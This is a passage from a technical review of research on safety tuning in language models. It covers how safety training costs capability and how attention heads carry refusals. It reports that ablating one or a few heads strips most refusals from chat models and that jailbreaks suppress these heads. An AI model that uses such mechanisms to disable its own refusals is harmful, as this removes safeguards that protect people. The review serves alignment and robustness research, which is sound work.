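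Small cosines can still be informative. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares gradients with the direction from a model's aligned weights back to its pretrained ones. Over all the weights, the cosines were about 0.006 even where the two were significantly correlated. In one matrix of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, counting only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most raised the cosine from 0.029 to 0.119. Cosines computed over different numbers of weights are therefore hard to compare.

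The utility gradient is especially hard to measure in a model that is already well trained. At a minimum of the utility loss, the gradient is zero, and moving away raises the loss only through curvature. An instruction-tuned model is unlikely to be exactly at a minimum for any benchmark, so some gradient remains, but part of it may reflect answer format. If the model tends to write "The answer is B" and the answer key has only "B", the gradient will favour bare letters, whatever the model knows about the subject.

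Sampling noise can make a head with a weak utility gradient look less conflicted than it is. Suppose that a head's true utility gradient has norm 0.1 and that the gradients of single examples differ from it by a typical distance of 5. Averaging 500 examples, the number in CAST's utility sample, reduces the error to $5/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.22, which is still twice the norm of the true gradient. Because the gradients have so many dimensions, the error is probably almost perpendicular to the safety gradient, so it makes the measured utility gradient longer but hardly changes its dot product with the safety gradient. A true cosine of −0.6 between the two gradients would then appear as about −0.25.

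### Removing the opposing part of the gradient

If gradient conflict causes the loss of utility, an obvious remedy is to remove the part of each safety step that opposes utility. PCGrad does this. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, developed it for networks that learn several tasks at once. When the dot product is negative, PCGrad replaces the safety gradient with

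$$g_s' = g_s - \frac{g_s\cdot g_u}{\|g_u\|^2}\, g_u$$

Take a model with two weights, a safety gradient of (1, 0) and a utility gradient of (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, so an ordinary safety step raises the utility loss by $0.5\eta$, ignoring curvature. The squared norm of the utility gradient is 1.25, and the correction gives

$$g_s' = (1, 0) + 0.4\,(-0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)$$

The dot product of (0.8, 0.4) with the utility gradient is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so the two are perpendicular and the gradient term disappears. The safety loss now falls by $0.8\eta$ instead of $\eta$. In general, the correction keeps a fraction $1 - \cos^2\phi$ of the progress on safety. It loses 1 percent of that progress at a cosine of −0.1 and 36 percent at −0.6. If the gradients are exactly opposed, the step is zero and training can stall.

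When a model trains on both tasks, PCGrad corrects the utility gradient in the same way, to (0, 1), and adds the two results. Yu and colleagues point out that conflict does no harm by itself in this setting, because following the sum of the gradients still lowers the sum of the losses. They argue that the trouble comes when conflict coincides with high curvature and with one gradient that is much larger than the other. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and curvature makes the step worse for the weaker task than the gradients suggest. They proved that PCGrad gives a lower total loss after one large enough step if the curvature is high and

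$$\cos\phi \le -\frac{2\|g_s\|\,\|g_u\|}{\|g_s\|^2+\|g_u\|^2}$$

When the two gradients are equally long, this requires them to point in exactly opposite directions. If one is ten times as long as the other, any cosine between them below about −0.2 is enough. Tuning on refusals alone is an extreme case of imbalance, because the utility gradient does not affect the step.

When Cai and colleagues tuned all of Llama's heads, average utility fell from 66.1 to 36.8 without PCGrad but only to 59.7 with it, and safety was almost the same. Correcting the whole gradient thus prevented more than three-quarters of the loss without anyone choosing heads. A similar correction mattered much less in SAVeR², probably because that method already trains on reasoning problems.

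PCGrad does not change all heads equally, so the Llama result does not imply that conflict is spread over the whole model. PCGrad adds a multiple of the utility gradient, so a head with a large utility gradient receives a large correction. In the example of heads A and B, the correction to head B is ten times as big as the correction to head A. Cai and colleagues criticise PCGrad for applying a uniform rule to all parameters, but a uniform rule could still have most of its effect on a few heads.

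PCGrad's success does not prove that the safety and utility gradients conflicted at the start. After one safety step, the utility gradient becomes approximately $g_u - \eta H g_s$. If the curvature along $g_s$ is positive, the new utility gradient opposes the safety gradient more than the old one. PCGrad recomputes both gradients at every step, so it can also counter damage caused by curvature.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, tracked the conflict while they trained a Llama model to classify the sentiment of film reviews and to refuse harmful requests. The two gradients had a negative dot product in a large fraction of steps. This is limited evidence of conflict, because unrelated gradients would also have a negative dot product about half the time. The model was also learning a new task, so its task gradient was probably much larger than the utility gradient of a model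 that only has to keep its existing abilities.

### Where gradient corrections fall short

Utility covers many skills, and PCGrad can fail to protect several at once. Suppose the gradient for mathematics is (−0.5, 1) and the gradient for coding is (0, −1). Correcting the safety gradient to remove its conflict with mathematics gives (0.8, 0.4), which opposes coding. Correcting that result for coding gives (0.8, 0), which opposes mathematics again. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) also notes that PCGrad's convergence guarantee covers only two tasks.

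The optimiser can also reintroduce conflict. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, averages the current gradient with earlier ones and rescales the result separately for each weight. With the default setting, the current gradient makes up only 10 percent of the average. If the rescaling cuts the second part of (0.8, 0.4) to a quarter, the update becomes (0.8, 0.1), which conflicts with the mathematics gradient because their dot product is −0.3. In *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026) studied this problem in networks that solve physics equations. Adjusting Adam's output as well as its input improved their results by 19 to 28 percent. They did not test language models, but the same arithmetic applies to any network trained with Adam.

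Another option is to respond to the loss instead of the gradient. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, did this for the reverse problem of keeping a model safe while it learns a new task. After each task step they measure the safety loss, and if it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, they move the weights back:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{L_s(\theta)-\tau}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s$$

They also cap the size of this correction. Without the cap, it would return the loss exactly to the threshold, according to a linear approximation. The measurement comes after the step, so it detects damage from curvature as well as from conflicting gradients.

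Any such correction protects only what its reference data represent. Chen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with some harmful examples mixed in. When the safety examples had little in common with the training data, attacks succeeded 68.8 percent of the time. The rate fell to 11.4 percent with more similar examples, but rose to 16.6 percent with examples almost the same as the training data, probably because they covered too few kinds of harm. A utility gradient computed from multiple-choice questions could likewise fail to protect performance on written mathematics.

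### Updates that leave ordinary inputs alone

PCGrad removes one direction from each step. Null-space methods impose a much stronger condition, which is that the update should have no effect on the inputs a layer receives during ordinary tasks. Let $W$ be a weight matrix and let the columns of $K$ be its inputs on a sample of general tasks. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

$$(W+\Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

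and the matrix gives the same outputs as before on that sample. For example, suppose that each input is a list of three numbers and that the third is always zero on general tasks. An update can then change the weights that multiply the third number as much as it likes. It will affect only other inputs, ideally those from harmful requests.

If every updated matrix met this condition exactly, the first layer's outputs on the sample would stay the same, so the next layer would receive the same inputs, and so on up to the final answer. The gradient term, the curvature term and all the cross terms between heads would then be zero on the sampled tasks.

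Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They ran the model on 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks, then looked for input directions that these tasks barely use in each matrix. The eigenvectors of $KK^{\top}$ are perpendicular input directions, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the sample uses that direction. Niu and colleagues kept the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005 as the columns of $\hat U$ and multiplied every safety gradient by $\hat U\hat U^{\top}$, which removes the gradient's components in all other directions.

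The eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the protection is only approximate. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct, in percent, alongside those of two methods that train on preference pairs. One uses only safety preferences, and the other, BFPO, also trains on general capability data.

| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH | MMLU |
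|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 34.2 | 75.4 | 27.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO on safety preferences | 5.7 | 14.8 | 62.6 | 22.9 | 57.8 |
| BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 78.3 | 28.1 | 64.0 |
| Null-space method | 0.2 | 16.8 | 76.4 | 27.1 | 63.6 |

The null-space method made the model about as safe as DPO did on SORRY-Bench and much safer on HarmBench, without the 13-point loss in mathematics. Its largest loss on seven capability benchmarks was about three points, on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 41.9 to 19.5 percent, and no capability score fell by as much as 0.1 points. None of the benchmarks tested over-refusal, so the method may have made the models refuse more harmless requests without this showing in the scores.

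DPO and reinforcement learning differ in many ways, so a better comparison keeps the algorithm the same. When Niu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with no constraint, the models became safe but clearly less capable. Adding the standard penalty for drifting from the original model protected capability but lost much of the safety. Only the projection did well on both, which suggests that the direction of the update matters more than its overall size.

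This fits the idea that much of the capability loss arises when safety updates also act on the inputs of ordinary tasks. It doesn't show whether the loss sits in particular heads, because the projection applies throughout the model. The trade-off also remained. When Niu and colleagues increased the protected sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, utility rose but safety fell. A larger sample protects more directions and leaves fewer for safety training, so at least some of what the model learned about safety must have used directions that general tasks also use.

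*DNAlign* (2026) adds control signals to the model's activations and applies a null-space projection to those signals rather than to weight updates. This approach also requires harmful and ordinary requests to produce different activations.

### Low-rank updates

Low-rank tuning (LoRA) limits the number of directions in which an update can change each matrix, without measuring which directions ordinary tasks use. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank-one updates can make reasoning models safe with little loss of capability. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), Mou, Zhou and colleagues found a similar benefit in ordinary instruction-following models. They fine-tuned three models on safe responses to 4,000 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the results for two of the models, in percent.

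| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks, WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All weights | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All weights | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Low-rank | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |

The Llama result is more convincing because both versions became almost equally safe. Full fine-tuning lowered its MMLU score far below the 25 percent that guessing would give, so the model had not simply forgotten facts. Mou and colleagues inspected the answers and found that such models often refused harmless instructions. In Qwen, low-rank tuning preserved more capability, but more jailbreaks still worked.

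Mou and colleagues think the difference comes from the direction of the update. Its size does not explain the difference, because in most layers low-rank tuning changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, yet changed the activations less on harmless prompts. To compare directions, they took the eight input directions that each original matrix amplifies most and the eight that its update amplifies most, then computed the largest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. It was usually below 0.1 for low-rank tuning and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

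This is only indirect evidence. A matrix can strongly amplify a direction that ordinary inputs rarely contain, so an update that overlaps little with the original weights can still have a large effect on ordinary tasks. The null-space method measures those inputs directly. Mou and colleagues found more overlap, and more damage to general performance, when they trained low-rank updates on finance or code. That agrees with their explanation, but other differences between the datasets could also account for it.

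Xue and Mirzasoleiman use a linear model to suggest a more specific mechanism. Their model starts at the minimum of the base task's loss, so the utility gradient is zero and does not conflict with the safety gradient. The two tasks also depend on perpendicular sets of input directions. Full fine-tuning still erases the base task because the safety data contain only faint noise in the directions that matter for it. Weights on those directions add small errors to the safety answers, so training gradually drives them to zero.

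A low-rank update has too few directions to do all of this. It uses its rank first on the safety task, where the gain is greatest. Any spare rank can then erase part of the base task, but only a small part if that task is spread over many directions. In the simulations, the base tasks' effective number of directions ranged from 1.2 to 118.5, so one spare rank could erase up to 83 percent of the simplest task but less than 1 percent of the most complex.

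If language models behave like this, much of the safety tax comes from changes that aren't necessary for safety. These changes could occur in any weight matrix, and measuring gradient conflict before training would not reveal them. However, language models are not linear, and real safety and utility tasks almost certainly share some directions.

Low rank alone does not prevent damage, since the CAST runs that harmed Llama so much were also low-rank, at rank 32. Mou and colleagues used rank 8 on what appears to be the same model and lost almost nothing, but with different training data and benchmarks. Placement may also matter. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's 14-billion-parameter model, updating 16 middle layers gave a better trade-off than updating 16 early or late ones. Within the MLPs, updating only the up-projection, one of the two matrices applied to the MLP's input, worked about as well as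 updating the whole MLP. These results are evidence that the trade-off depends on which weights are updated, but they concern MLPs, which the CAST experiments leave frozen.

### Averaging the old and new weights

An older remedy leaves training as it is and partly undoes the result. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, took the weights before alignment, $\theta_0$, and after it, $\theta_1$, and averaged them:

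$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

They aligned OpenLLaMA-3B for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so their results concern the alignment tax in general. As alignment proceeded, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved before it declined. They compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, low-rank updates and training the model to imitate its earlier version. All the methods reduced the tax but also lowered the alignment reward, and averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every case. Averaging also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the mix contained four times as much pretraining text as alignment data.

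The loss expansion may explain why averaging works so well. Going halfway from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ halves the gradient term but cuts the curvature term to a quarter. Rewards usually improve quickly at first and then level off. If the reward follows a parabola with its peak at $\theta_1$, the halfway point has three-quarters of the gain. Averaging would then keep most of the alignment and avoid most of the curvature damage. Lin and colleagues instead argue that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, and that their average is less likely to fail because it can use both sets.

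They also divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the middle or last block gave different trade-offs between reward and capability, but averaging only the first eight layers improved both. In those layers, alignment training had gone further than either aim required, so partly undoing it did not force a choice between them.

Lin and colleagues used this finding to choose a separate value of $\alpha$ for each block, maximising the reward while keeping the mean fixed. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, the method raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1 to 9.3 percent. The reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some alignment tax remains.

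The tax differs between blocks, so it is not uniform across depth. But each block contains eight or nine layers, with all their heads and MLPs, so the experiment can't distinguish a few very damaging heads from hundreds of slightly damaging ones.

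## Finding the attention heads that refusals depend on

Removing attention heads one at a time can show which heads matter, unlike averaging whole blocks of layers. Researchers have mostly used this approach to find the heads a model needs to refuse harmful requests, often called safety heads. Their results differ greatly. One chat model lost most of its refusals when researchers altered a single head, while others kept nearly all of theirs after researchers removed 20 heads.

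### Measuring what changes without a head

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues introduced the Safety Head Important Score, or Ships. They run a model on a harmful request $q$, with and without head $h$, and compare the probabilities of each possible next token:

$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid q;\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid q;\theta\setminus h)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\theta\setminus h$ for the same weights with head $h$ ablated. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the intact model starts its answer with "I" (as in "I cannot help") 95 percent of the time and with "Sure" 5 percent of the time. If ablating the head makes the split even, the head scores 0.49. If ablating it only shifts the split to 94 and 6 percent, the head scores 0.001.

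The score rises with any change in the output, whether or not the model becomes more compliant. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals all begin in much the same way, so a departure from the usual opening is probably a move towards compliance. But a head would also score highly if the model wrote nonsense without it. The main advantage of Ships is speed. It took about 6 hours on one GPU, compared with an estimated 850 for methods in which the model writes a full answer each time.

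A second version of Ships looks for heads that matter across a whole set of harmful requests, $Q$. Zhou and colleagues collect the top layer's activations for all the requests and extract the few patterns that account for most of the variation. They do the same with the head ablated, then add up the angles between the two sets of patterns:

$$\text{Ships}(Q,h) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \arccos \sigma_k$$

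Here $r$ is the number of patterns they keep, and $\sigma_k$ is the cosine of the $k$-th angle. If a single main pattern moved from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine would be 0.8 and the angle about 37 degrees.

Heads may also work together, so Zhou and colleagues added Sahara, a search for groups of heads. Sahara picks the head with the highest score, keeps it ablated, picks the head that then adds most to the score, and so on. In a model with 1,024 heads, finding a group of three this way takes 3,069 measurements, whereas testing every group of three would take more than 178 million. Sahara can miss heads that substitute for each other, because ablating either one alone changes little.

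### The effect of one head in Llama-2

Zhou and colleagues tested two chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, on three sets of harmful requests. When they ablated the highest-scoring head in Llama-2-7b-chat by evening out its attention, the share of requests that the model answered rose from 4 to 64 percent. By their count, this changed 0.006 percent of the model's parameters. In Vicuna, the share rose from 27 to 55 percent. Ablating most other heads individually made almost no difference.

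The size of the effect depended on the prompt. With Meta's official prompt format, the intact Llama model answered none of the requests, and the ablated one answered somewhat more than 30 percent. The effect usually peaked at about three ablated heads. Beyond that, the models often wrote nonsense, which the evaluation counted as harmless.

The percentages are rough because Zhou and colleagues identified refusals by keywords. Their list included "I cannot", "illegal" and "However", so a harmful answer containing "However" would count as a refusal. An irrelevant answer with none of the listed words could count as harmful. They read outputs to improve the list. Such errors are unlikely to explain a rise of 60 points.

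The highest-scoring heads in the two models overlapped considerably. Both models come from the same pretrained Llama-2-7b but had different fine-tuning, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that pretraining largely determines which heads matter for safety.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found evidence that pretraining supplies only part of the mechanism. It studied OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout training. The direction separating refused requests from answered ones in the pretrained model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the refusal direction in the finished model. This is above chance, but it means that later training built most of the refusal direction. Directions representing moral content, by contrast, formed during pretraining and changed much less afterwards. The two findings would be consistent if pretraining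 produces heads that pick up harmful content and safety training connects them to refusal.

### Measuring what a head adds to the refusal direction

Another way to rank heads looks at what they write to the running sum. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, a different group from the one behind *Safety Tax*, take each head's output $O_h$ at the last token of a harmful prompt and project it onto the refusal direction $r$:

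$$s_h = \frac{|O_h\cdot r|}{\|r\|}$$

Suppose the refusal direction is (3, 4), which has length 5. A head that writes (2, 1) scores 10/5 = 2. A head that writes (4, −3) produces a much larger output but scores zero, because its output is perpendicular to the refusal direction.

The formula ignores the sign, so a head that writes (−2, −1) also scores 2, although it pushes the model away from refusing. Heads that suppress refusal can therefore rank alongside heads that promote it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes heads that suppress refusal while a model reasons.

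Huang and colleagues scored the heads of four chat models on 50 harmful prompts, then switched off the highest-scoring ones and had another model judge the answers. The models gave substantially more harmful answers once a moderate number of heads were off. Switching off 50 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads, for example, made it comply with a request it had refused before. That is a small share of its heads, but far more than the single head in Llama-2. With around 200 heads off, the models' answers became very short or incoherent. Qwen-7B, an early Qwen model, instead began to reply that it was not sure what the user meant, and did so in 36 percent of cases with 150 heads off.

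The two rankings also differ by layer, with Zhou and colleagues finding safety heads mainly in early layers and Huang and colleagues finding them mostly in the middle and upper layers. We would expect this if some heads detect harmful content and others turn that information into a refusal. An early head that detects harmful content might write almost nothing along the refusal direction, so its projection would be small. Removing it could still stop the refusal, because later heads would not receive that information.

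*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) supports this account with an activation-patching experiment. The researchers distinguished detection heads from refusal heads, then swapped only the detection heads' outputs between matched harmful and neutral prompts. In five of six models, this changed how much the refusal heads wrote along the refusal direction. Inserting the neutral outputs into the harmful run closed 20 to 35 percent of the gap between the two runs, and the reverse swap closed 39 to 71 percent. The detection heads therefore influence the refusal heads, but other parts of the model also contribute.

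A high projection does not show that a head is specific to safety either. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions that a model cannot answer, such as questions about fictional people. They matched the prompts closely in topic and wording. In all six models, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A head that writes along one direction will usually write along the other.

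### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang and colleagues see it as a weakness that refusal is concentrated in a few heads, because a jailbreak only has to affect those heads. In their tests, jailbreak prompts consistently lowered the combined score of the eight highest-scoring heads. They address this with attention head-level dropout, which switches heads off at random during safety training.

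When the model trains on harmful requests, each head in every layer has a 50 percent chance of being off. The outputs of the remaining heads are doubled, which keeps the expected total the same. All heads stay on for harmless requests. If $L_{\text{harmful}}$ and $L_{\text{harmless}}$ are the losses on the two kinds of request, training minimises

$$L = 0.2\,L_{\text{harmful}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{harmless}}$$

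Dropout trains a model to spread refusals across several heads. With each head randomly turned off in half of the training steps, a refusal that depended on one head would fail half the time, but one that any of five heads could produce would fail in only one step out of 32. After training with dropout, harmful answers increased much more slowly as Huang and colleagues removed heads.

The table shows results before and after this training, in percent. AutoDAN-HGA, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, was the most successful of four attacks against the retrained Qwen2. OR-Bench consists of harmless prompts that models often refuse.

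| Model | Harmful answers, AutoDAN-HGA | MMLU | GSM8K (mathematics) | Refusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 71 → 0 | 46.4 → 45.6 | 23.0 → 21.4 | 79.1 → 81.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 → 1.3 | 65.0 → 63.8 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 62.6 → 60.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 100 → 2 | 54.2 → 53.2 | 50.3 → 49.9 | 54.3 → 54.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 → 21 | 69.9 → 70.0 | 73.2 → 73.0 | 14.5 → 13.3 |

The models became much more resistant to jailbreaks. The largest drop on any of seven capability benchmarks was 2.5 points, and over-refusal barely changed. However, the comparison is with the original models, not with models that had the same extra training without dropout, so it is unclear how much of the added resistance comes from spreading refusal over more heads.

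Other features of the training may also have protected utility. Harmless requests made up four-fifths of the loss. The models trained on their own answers, which Xie and colleagues found reduces the safety tax. Dropout may have helped too, because Huang and colleagues report that lower dropout rates could lead to overfitting and a notable loss of utility.

Spreading refusal over many components may not always be free of side effects. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three pretrained models to refuse, using supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning, and ORPO, a form of preference training. They then used patching to see which components the refusals depended on. In Gemma-2-9B, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO spread refusal evenly over the components, and the resulting models refused 36 and 32 percent of harmless XSTest prompts, respectively.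 Fine-tuning with reasoning spread it unevenly, and that model refused only 1 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the even spread of effects across heads contributes to over-refusal, but their Llama results make this doubtful. After supervised fine-tuning, a single head had the dominant effect in Llama-3.1-8B, yet the model refused 60 percent of the harmless prompts.

### Why ablation studies disagree

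Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, removed up to 20 heads that attend strongly to safety-relevant text and found that at most one refusal per model changed across 50 prompts. Chance alone cannot explain the difference between this result and the 60-point effect in Llama-2, because if removing the heads changed more than about 11 percent of answers, 50 prompts would very probably have produced more than one change.

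The ranking criterion is one likely reason. A head's attention pattern shows where the head gets its information, but not what it copies or whether later layers use what it copies. Ships and Sahara choose heads by how much removing them changes the model's output or activations, so they are more likely to find heads whose removal affects refusals.

Ranking heads by attention can still find ones involved in refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes heads that attend strongly to an empty reasoning section placed before the model's answer. Removing these heads weakened the model's internal signs of refusal more than removing random heads did.

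#### Differences between models and training methods

Results from Llama-2 may not carry over to later models. Even within one model, the training method can change which components matter. When Nguyen and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect was an attention head that worked against refusal. When they fine-tuned the model with reasoning, it was an MLP in the last layer. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs, and the head's effect was less than half as large as after supervised fine-tuning. The training objective seems to affect how much refusal depends on heads, since supervised fine-tuning and fine-tuning with reasoning used matched data, though the ORPO data differed somewhat.

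#### Evening out attention, zeroing and averaging

The ablation method may explain much of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues got their largest effects by evening out a head's attention, whereas Srivastava and Panda zeroed the heads' outputs. When Zhou and colleagues nearly eliminated the outputs of groups of heads chosen by Sahara in Llama-2-7b-chat, harmful answers rose by an average of at most 2 points on each of two test sets. Evening out the attention raised them by 63 and 68 points.

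The two methods' lists of the ten highest-scoring heads hardly overlapped. Removing heads' outputs did matter when Zhou and colleagues chose heads separately for each request, with average rises of 22 and 30 points. Later layers may compensate less well for the misleading output of a head with evened-out attention than for a missing output.

Researchers can also replace a head's output with its average over many prompts, which is called mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zeroing the output removes both its average and the part that varies with the prompt, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Zeroing can therefore push the model into a state that never occurred in training. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), mean ablation reduces this risk.

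In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) show why the choice can matter. They measure how far an intervention moves a component from its value on one kind of prompt towards its value on the opposite kind. Suppose a component's output is 5 on harmful requests and 3 on harmless ones. Replacing the output with the average, 4, removes the distinction. Replacing it with zero moves it far past the harmless value, so later layers receive an exaggerated signal that the request is harmless. If the values were reversed, zeroing would exaggerate the signal of harm and could make the model refuse more.

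Zeroing and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads that Llama-3.1-8B relies on for GSM8K reduced performance by about 41 percent with zeroing and 36 percent with mean ablation. Removing five random heads reduced it by only about 6 percent.

#### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component of a model, other components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this self-repair between whole layers. After researchers switched off one attention layer, another had a larger effect on the output. The paper notes that this makes it unclear which layer is responsible, since one produces the behavior in the intact model and the other can take over when the first is removed.

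Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads. They measured how much each head directly adds to the logit of the correct next token, the model's raw score for that token before conversion to a probability. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next.

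Part of the repair is arithmetic. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the running sum by a measure of its size. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, and removing a head takes away 0.5 but also makes the running sum 2 percent smaller. The model now divides by a smaller number, so the logit becomes 9.5/0.98, or about 9.7. The loss is 0.3 instead of 0.5, although no other head has changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

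Ahmad and colleagues propose that much of the rest comes from components that already oppose the removed signal in the intact model. They write a component's contribution to the answer as

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal from an earlier component, $a$ is the contribution without that signal, and $\gamma$ is a fixed number. The signal has strength 1 in the intact model and 0 when researchers neutralise it. If $a = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$, the component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 without the signal. It seems to come to the rescue, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

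Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions in four chat models. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. The researchers studied only judgements of whether statements are true, so it is uncertain how far this explanation applies to refusal. If refusal works similarly, ablation will underestimate the contribution of heads whose removal weakens this opposition.

#### Measurement errors

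Counting refusals can hide an effect. If removing a head lowers the probability of a refusal from 99 to 70 percent, a model that always writes its most likely answer will still refuse. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Juli Huang, 2026) recommends measuring probabilities for this reason. On a copying task, the small model GPT-2 was right 99.5 percent of the time, so its accuracy could easily stay high even if it became less confident.

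Some ablations do not remove the intended head. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the output weights had mixed the heads together. In GPT-2, the code's results had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods had none of their five most important heads in common.

### Why safety heads need not carry the safety tax

A head whose removal damages refusals might also matter for everything else the model does. The five heads that Huang selected in GPT-2 affected copying far more than random heads did, but a larger rerun gave no good evidence that their effect was specific to copying. Zhou and colleagues checked for general damage in Llama-2-7b-chat with five tests of reading comprehension, common sense and science knowledge. Ablating the safety heads lowered the test scores only slightly. These multiple-choice tests could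 miss damage to written mathematics, but the results suggest that refusal depends on these heads more than general ability does.

Training these heads could still reduce utility, because it can also change their output on ordinary prompts.

Refusals can depend on an attention head without depending on the changes that alignment made to it. Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention weights in an aligned model with those from its pretrained version, left all the other weights as they were, and found that the model remained nearly as safe. The changes to its attention weights were therefore largely unnecessary for safety, although the CAST experiments show that training heads can be enough to produce refusals.

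Ablation therefore cannot show which heads cause the safety tax, and CAST uses it only to help choose which heads to train.

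## Scoring each head for conflict between safety and utility

Before safety tuning begins, CAST combines the gradient angle and the ablation measure into one conflict score for each attention head. Cai and colleagues use the score only to rank heads by risk, so it doesn't need to predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

### Gradients from two sets of prompts

For the diagnosis, Cai and colleagues used 500 questions from the knowledge test MMLU to represent utility and 500 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak to represent safety. WildJailbreak contains harmful and harmless prompts, with and without jailbreak wording, but they used only direct harmful requests. They left out harmless prompts so that the safety gradient would reflect only refusal.

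Both losses measure how improbable the model finds a target text:

$$L_s = -\text{mean}\,\log p(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmful prompt}), \qquad L_u = -\text{mean}\,\log p(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{question})$$

For each head $h$, they compute the gradients of the two losses with respect to that head's query weights. They then turn the cosine of the angle between the gradients into a number from 0 to 1:

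$$O(h) = \frac{1-\cos\bigl(g_s^{(h)},\,g_u^{(h)}\bigr)}{2}$$

$O$ is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are exactly opposed.

The training data differ from this safety sample. Half of the 10,000 training examples are harmless prompts, and half of the harmful ones use jailbreak wording. The refusal gradient therefore represents only part of what the model will learn. If learning to answer harmless prompts moves a head's weights in a direction that also helps utility, $O$ will overstate the conflict for that head.

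### Ablation ranks and the final score

Because a head with opposing gradients can still be redundant, Cai and colleagues also ablate each head and record two changes:

$$H_u(h) = \bigl|\text{accuracy without } h - \text{accuracy}\bigr|, \qquad H_s(h) = \bigl|\text{refusal rate without } h - \text{refusal rate}\bigr|$$

Accuracy is measured on the MMLU questions. A classifier judges the responses to the harmful prompts, and the "refusal rate" is the share it judges harmless, so a confused reply can count as a refusal.

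Accuracy and refusals may change by very different amounts, so they convert each set of changes into percentile ranks between 0 and 1. A head with a utility rank of 0.9 changes accuracy more than 90 percent of the heads do. If $R_u$ and $R_s$ are the two ranks, functional sensitivity and the conflict score are

$$S(h) = e^{R_u(h)-R_s(h)}, \qquad C(h) = O(h)\times S(h)$$

$S$ can range from 0.37, for a head that matters only for refusal, to 2.72, for one that matters only for utility. The idea is that developers can train refusal into a head more safely if general ability doesn't depend on it.

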